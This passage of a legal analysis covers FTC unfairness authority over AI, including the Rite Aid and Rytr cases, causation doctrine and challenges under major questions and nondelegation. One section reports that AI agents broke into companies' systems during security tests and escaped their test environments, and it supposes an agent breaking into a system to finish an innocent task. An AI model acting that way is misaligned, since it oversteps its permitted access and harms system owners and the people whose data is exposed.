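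But the FTC has since adopted Phillips's position, on a date that Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* gives as 7 August 2026. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* rules out all discrimination claims under Section 5, including those about intentional discrimination. The FTC announced a 2–0 vote. It also changed the Passport settlement and two others, and according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, it will no longer monitor or enforce them.

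Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman, objected to the theory as a commissioner in 2024. He wrote that it would mean Congress had passed "the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history" in 1938 and no one had noticed until 2022. He also accused Khan's majority of avoiding the courts. In August 2024 the majority included an unfairness count in a settlement with one car dealer, Coulter. The next day it left that count out of a nearly identical complaint against another dealer, Asbury, which was going to contest the case. No court has ruled on the FTC's theory, although a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar one from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2023.

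The FTC says it will still sue lenders for intentional discrimination under the lending law, but that may not help much with AI. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that a model can learn to reproduce racial gaps from where people shop or bank, even if race is not an input and no one intends the result. Later commissioners could revive the theory, because the policy statement does not bind them.

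### Rite Aid and Rytr

The FTC can also challenge harmful AI without relying on a claim of discrimination. In December 2023 it accused Rite Aid of using face recognition unfairly in hundreds of pharmacies between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with a database of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and alerted staff when it found a match. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

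The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. But it based its unfairness count on Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, rejecting blurry photographs and training staff. This is the data security approach that Selbst and Barocas recommend. The count also fits the three-part test quite easily. A false accusation is a more concrete injury than an insult to a group, and shoppers could not avoid the cameras because Rite Aid mostly did not tell them about the system. The company could presumably have caught many thieves with a more careful system.

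Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a consent order that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. The FTC could probably bring the same case under its 2026 policy, since an innocent white customer searched by staff suffers the same injury as a customer of another race.

Rite Aid had bought its technology from outside vendors, and its contract with one of them disclaimed any promise of accuracy. The FTC pursued Rite Aid and not the companies that made the technology. In September 2024 it pursued the developer of an AI tool, Rytr, which sold a writing assistant. One feature could turn a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review, including particulars the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had given them the means to deceive people and that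 offering the feature was itself unfair. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the consent order banned Rytr from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials.

Ferguson dissented, joined by Melissa Holyoak. Zweifel-Keegan's column for an association of privacy professionals, *A view from DC*, recounts Ferguson's argument that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. Ferguson thought the FTC was punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and feared this would discourage innovation. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew the order. It concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

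### When a toolmaker causes the harm

Section 45(n) does not specify whether a practice "causes" an injury when a customer's choice comes in between. The leading case is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran Qchex, a website that let people create and send cheques. It did little to check that users owned the accounts they drew on, and fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the losses, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company can be liable for helping a fraudulent scheme "if the injury was a predictable consequence" of its actions, even if it did not intend the fraud. The Third Circuit took a similar view of the hackers in *Wyndham*, holding that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else is the more immediate cause.

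These decisions make Ferguson's position in Rytr harder to defend as a general rule, since a toolmaker can be liable even when its users are the ones who lie. But Neovi was much more closely connected to the losses than Rytr was. It created and delivered the bad cheques itself, and continued after learning that fraud was common. Rytr produced drafts, and in its complaint the FTC counted drafts rather than buyers misled by fake reviews.

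The FTC might have had a stronger case against Rytr if it had challenged only the details the tool invented. An honest customer who wants help writing a review gains nothing from made-up facts about the product. Rytr could have limited the tool to what the customer told it and kept nearly all of the benefit. This argument doesn't support a ban on the whole review feature, and even the narrower case would have needed evidence that the fake reviews were reaching buyers or probably would.

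Causation is easier to prove against the maker of a biased hiring test, because the test screens out the wrong people even when the employer uses it as intended. The vendor can still point out that the employer made the final decision. But if the vendor knew that employers would follow the scores, the rejections were a predictable consequence of selling the test. This considerably strengthens Selbst and Barocas's argument about vendors, although it would not settle whether a job applicant counts as a consumer.

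### AI agents and the 2026 investigation

Ferguson has generally wanted the FTC to keep a limited role in AI. According to Koenig (2026), *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, he told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that uses AI, but should not oversee the whole technology. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into real companies' computers during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

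At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said that existing law should come first and criticised companies for talking about agents as if they were people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable for harm if the tests lead to hacks.

This can be reconciled with his Rytr dissent, because Ferguson seems to put responsibility on whoever directs the tool. Rytr's subscribers decided to generate the reviews, while the developer gave the instructions in the security tests. That principle doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into a system to complete it, since the customer didn't ask for a break-in and the developer didn't assign the task. Under *Neovi*, the FTC could ask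 whether the developer should have predicted the break-in, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would find it harder to deny that it should have.

The three-part test would also require an injury to consumers. If an agent's attack exposed people's personal data, those people could hardly have avoided the harm. The FTC could describe the practice narrowly as testing agents without properly isolating them from the internet. The developer would probably argue that realistic tests make AI safer, and the FTC would answer that better isolation would have preserved most of that benefit. If the only loss was a platform's repair bill, the FTC would first have to show that the platform counts as a consumer.

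On 30 September, Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over dangers to consumers (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A senior FTC official cited in the story said the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony, including from METR, a research group that tests AI models. The official said Ferguson had worried about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack made the matter more urgent. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the investigation began that summer.

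The FTC's legal theory is not publicly known, and the Reuters story does not give one. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that ABC News described the subject as possible "unfair or deceptive acts", but that neither ABC nor CBS identified the conduct under examination. Zweifel-Keegan mentions reports that the FTC is looking at safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that escaped their test environments. Poor controls might support an unfairness case, while a broken promise about safety would support a deception case. METR is a nonprofit and so is probably outside the FTC's reach under Section 5, which means the agency may want it mainly as a witness.

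## Major questions, Loper Bright and limits on delegation

A company accused of selling discriminatory AI could argue that the FTC has no power to decide the matter, even if its product meets all three parts of the unfairness test. Supreme Court decisions offer three grounds for this argument. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency without a meaningful standard. The Regulatory Review reports that Selbst and Barocas expected business groups to challenge the FTC in court, though they wrote before *Loper Bright*.

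### Is discriminatory AI a major question?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. The agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act, and the government expected the plan to cost billions of dollars and close dozens of coal plants.

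Courts now first decide whether the question is major. If it is, the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", not merely a plausible reading of the statute. In *My Unfair Lady*, a 2023 student note in the Columbia Business Law Review, Jack Malich identifies six factors that matter at the first step: the economic stakes, the political stakes, whether the power comes from an obscure part of the statute, whether Congress has considered and rejected similar legislation, whether the agency has used the power this way before, and whether it has relevant expertise.

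Six weeks after the decision, the FTC published its August 2022 notice on commercial surveillance and sought comments on possible rules. It asked, among many other questions, whether it could use its unfairness power to write antidiscrimination rules. Berin Szóka (2022), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, answered that extending discrimination law was "clearly a decision for Congress, not the FTC, to make". He pointed out that Americans had fought for a century after the Civil War over whether to pass a new civil rights law and what it should cover.

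Rebecca Slaughter had anticipated this objection in a statement issued with the notice. She wrote that the rules might be "consequential", but that the FTC would be using its "central authority" to define unfair or deceptive practices, as it had done in cases for nearly 100 years and in rules for nearly 50. Szóka replied that the EPA lost even though protecting the environment had always been its job.

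He is right that a long-standing general mission is not enough. But the EPA relied on a little-used part of its statute, while unfairness is one of the FTC's main powers. Selbst and Barocas's account of the agency's history also supports Slaughter. They describe the FTC as a central regulator of new technology that fills gaps in other laws, and write that its "actual charge is to regulate commerce broadly". But the FTC did not call discrimination unfair in any case until two months after the notice, which is a problem for their account.

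A rule against discriminatory AI in every industry would probably count as major under most of the other factors. Szóka cites an estimate that European companies spent more than $7.5 billion complying with the EU's general privacy law. Testing AI for bias might cost much less, but a rule covering every employer and product could still cost billions. Race is a contentious subject. Congress has long considered giving the FTC general responsibility for privacy or data security but has never done so. Joe Simons, then the FTC's chairman, asked for more authority in 2020. Expertise is harder to judge, because other agencies know more about discrimination in jobs and housing, but none of them specialises in phones that misread faces.

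A narrower rule would stand a better chance. For example, the FTC could require companies that sell hiring tests to measure error rates for men and women and report them to employers. The cost would fall on one industry, and the rule would resemble what the agency already expects of companies that store personal data. But courts also consider what else an agency could do with the power it claims. When the Supreme Court struck down the federal eviction ban during the pandemic, it worried that the same reading of the law would let the government order free grocery deliveries. A test vendor could make the same argument using Phillips's examples of dating apps and music recommendations.

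Douglas Ross recounts in ProMarket (2024) that a federal court in Florida used the major questions doctrine to find the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements probably unlawful. A Texas court threw out the ban for a different reason, holding that the FTC cannot write substantive rules about unfair methods of competition. That holding would not affect an AI rule based on unfair practices, because Congress expressly authorized rules on unfair practices in 1975.

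The major questions doctrine is less of a threat to a case against one company, the approach Selbst and Barocas emphasise. The Supreme Court decisions that Szóka relies on concerned measures that applied across an industry or the whole country, and he would leave less tangible harms to individual cases. In 2015 the Third Circuit rejected an early version of the argument from the hotel group Wyndham. Wyndham had cited a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and had argued that Congress would not have passed specific data security laws if Section 5 already covered the subject.

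The Third Circuit's ruling helps the FTC, but it came seven years before *West Virginia*, and data security was never as divisive as race. A judge could also reason that if a biased phone is unfair, the FTC has claimed power over every company whose product works better for some groups than for others, and could give that more weight than the small stakes of the first case.

### The ruling against the CFPB

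*Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023) is the closest decision so far. In March 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and other financial companies, told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. The policy would have covered bank accounts and other products outside the lending laws. Congress had copied the CFPB's unfairness test almost word for word from the FTC's.

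Business groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the change, holding that policing a whole industry for discrimination against any group the agency chose to protect was a major question. Companies were spending millions of dollars a year in response, and the policy would override states' decisions about which groups to protect.

The judge then found no clear authorization. Congress had not listed protected groups or defences in the CFPB's unfairness power, as it does in discrimination statutes. It had listed discrimination separately from unfair practices in the agency's objectives, but had not mentioned it in the section granting power over unfair practices. Congress had also said so explicitly where it wanted the CFPB to police discrimination, as in lending.

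The FTC argued in its 2026 policy statement that this reasoning also applies to Section 5, and some of it does. Congress gave the FTC the same separate power over discrimination in lending, and Section 5 has no list of protected groups either. But the contrast between "unfair" and "discrimination" comes from the CFPB's objectives in its statute, and the FTC Act contains nothing like it. The judge was also reviewing an industry-wide policy and did not have to consider a case against one company.

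The Texas ruling also binds only the parties. The FTC itself says the same of district court decisions it disagrees with. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the CFPB did not pursue the case that far.

Malich thinks the judge was wrong at both steps. The Supreme Court has found economic significance where costs ran to billions of dollars, not millions, and hardly anyone argues that banks should be free to discriminate by race. He counts four of the six factors in the CFPB's favour. At the second step, he argues that Congress expressly gave both agencies power over "unfair" practices and chose a flexible word because it could not foresee every unfair practice, so an agency that applies the word to a new practice is doing what Congress authorized.

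He also relies on *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. The justices reasoned that if a statute applies in situations Congress did not expect, that shows only that Congress wrote a broad law.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody noticed the power until 2022, but it does less to show that the authorization is clear, because judges use the major questions doctrine to stop agencies from finding very large powers in broad words. Malich also defends only a ban on intentional discrimination. He concedes that disparate impact is more likely to be a major question, since companies would find it harder to eliminate and some justices distrust the idea. Selbst and Barocas's phone maker probably meant no harm, so Malich's argument gives them little help with that example.

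In its 2026 statement, the FTC also argued that Congress would not have passed a law to fill gaps in civil rights statutes decades before writing those statutes. That argument is fair for the 1938 law, but Congress enacted the three-part test in 1994, thirty years after the Civil Rights Act, and neither included discrimination nor ruled it out.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984 to 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, a rule called Chevron deference after the case that established it. Ross cites a study of appeals courts in which agencies won almost 95% of the time when judges found a statute ambiguous and deferred, but less than 40% of the time when judges found no ambiguity and interpreted the statute themselves.

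*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, so judges must now find the best reading of a statute on their own. Katherine White explains in *Stay Inside the Lines* (2024) that the FTC will have to persuade courts that its interpretation is the best one, not just a reasonable one. Ross expects the loss of deference to matter less in the FTC's traditional work, because the agency seldom tested the limits of Section 5 under *Chevron* and so seldom needed deference. A case about discriminatory AI would test those limits.

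Judges may still give some weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned, consistent over time and grounded in expertise. The FTC would have trouble showing consistency because it reversed its position on discrimination in 2026. Courts owe the new position no more deference than the old one, so a future commission that returned to Selbst and Barocas's theory could still ask a judge to find it correct.

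The Supreme Court also recognised that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress may tell an agency to define a term, or it may use a flexible word such as "reasonable". In those cases, a judge decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them.

The FTC's power to write rules seems to fit this description. The Magnuson-Moss Act lets the agency define unfair practices and add requirements to prevent them. That would support a rule requiring bias testing if the underlying practice meets the three-part test.

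Section 45(n) is harder to classify because the phrase "no authority" seems to set a limit for judges to enforce, while words such as "substantial" and "reasonably" require case-by-case judgment. A sensible division would have judges decide what the words can cover and let the FTC apply them. A court would decide whether damage to a group's social standing can be an "injury". The FTC would mostly decide whether the time that dark-skinned phone owners lose outweighs the savings from not retraining the software.

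This division would leave Selbst and Barocas's argument about lost time largely intact, but a judge would have to accept their broader idea of injury. The division would help the FTC mainly when it writes a rule or decides a case in its own tribunal. If the agency sues a company directly in federal court, the judge applies the three-part test from the start, and the commissioners' view of the balance counts for much less.

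### Whether Congress can delegate this power at all

Even a clear authorization would be invalid if the Constitution did not allow Congress to delegate that power to the FTC. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute under this limit, known as the nondelegation doctrine, since 1935. It has allowed broad delegations as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

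Szóka argued in 2022 that a majority of the justices might soon demand more. He expected them to follow Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which would require Congress to make the policy judgments and leave agencies to find facts and fill in details. Much of the three-part test depends on facts, such as whether a practice causes losses and whether consumers can avoid them. But Szóka points out that the FTC also has to decide which injuries are serious enough and how to weigh them against benefits. In the phone example, evidence would not settle how much money an insult to a group is worth.

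Two justices commented on the FTC's power in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which arose from President Trump's dismissal of Slaughter from the agency. Consumer Finance Monitor quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the FTC has to give content to the "startlingly abstract" idea of unfair or deceptive practices. Justice Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, using the FTC as an example of agencies that make and enforce law "with hardly any statutory guidance".

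These remarks do not bind lower courts. The case was about the president's power to fire commissioners, and the justices could decide it without ruling on how much power Congress may give the commission. Jeff Sovern, a law professor at the University of Maryland, also noted that Congress did supply guidance on unfairness, in Section 45(n). Consumer Finance Monitor doubts that this would satisfy Gorsuch, who may think that only Congress can decide which business conduct is illegal, however much guidance it gives an agency.

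The publication's suggestion that all six conservative justices may be ready to revive the nondelegation doctrine seems too strong. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Roberts and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined an opinion that kept the intelligible principle test and upheld the funding of a telephone subsidy programme, while Gorsuch dissented. Under that test, Section 45(n) would probably give the FTC enough guidance.

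If the Court became stricter about delegation, an FTC rule would be more vulnerable to challenge than a case against one company. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry* (1935), the justices struck down a law that let the president approve binding codes of conduct for whole industries. They contrasted it with the FTC Act, under which the agency had to bring a complaint, hold a hearing and make findings that a court could review. A Magnuson-Moss rule looks more like those codes, although the FTC must hold hearings first.

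Some critics think disparate impact itself raises a delegation problem. Alison Somin, in *Disparate Impact As a Non-Delegation Violation and Major Question*, argues that it has essentially no limits and so gives agencies almost unlimited power. The objection is weaker against an unfairness case, because the FTC would have to satisfy the three-part test as well as show a statistical gap between groups.

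Szóka advises the FTC to protect itself by writing rules only about clear financial, physical, safety or health injuries. This might make judges less eager to intervene, but the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to read its own powers narrowly. A court could, however, read Section 5 narrowly to avoid the constitutional question. It would then probably allow the FTC's cases about money and safety but reject the claim about a group's social standing.

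In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating it as deceptive for AI companies to steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, instead of what users reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and the law firm Steptoe both connect the proposal to a fight over state AI laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal exceeds Section 5. A company could invoke the same three limits against the proposal, since its theory is new, it could displace state laws, and the guidance in Section 45(n) covers only unfairness.
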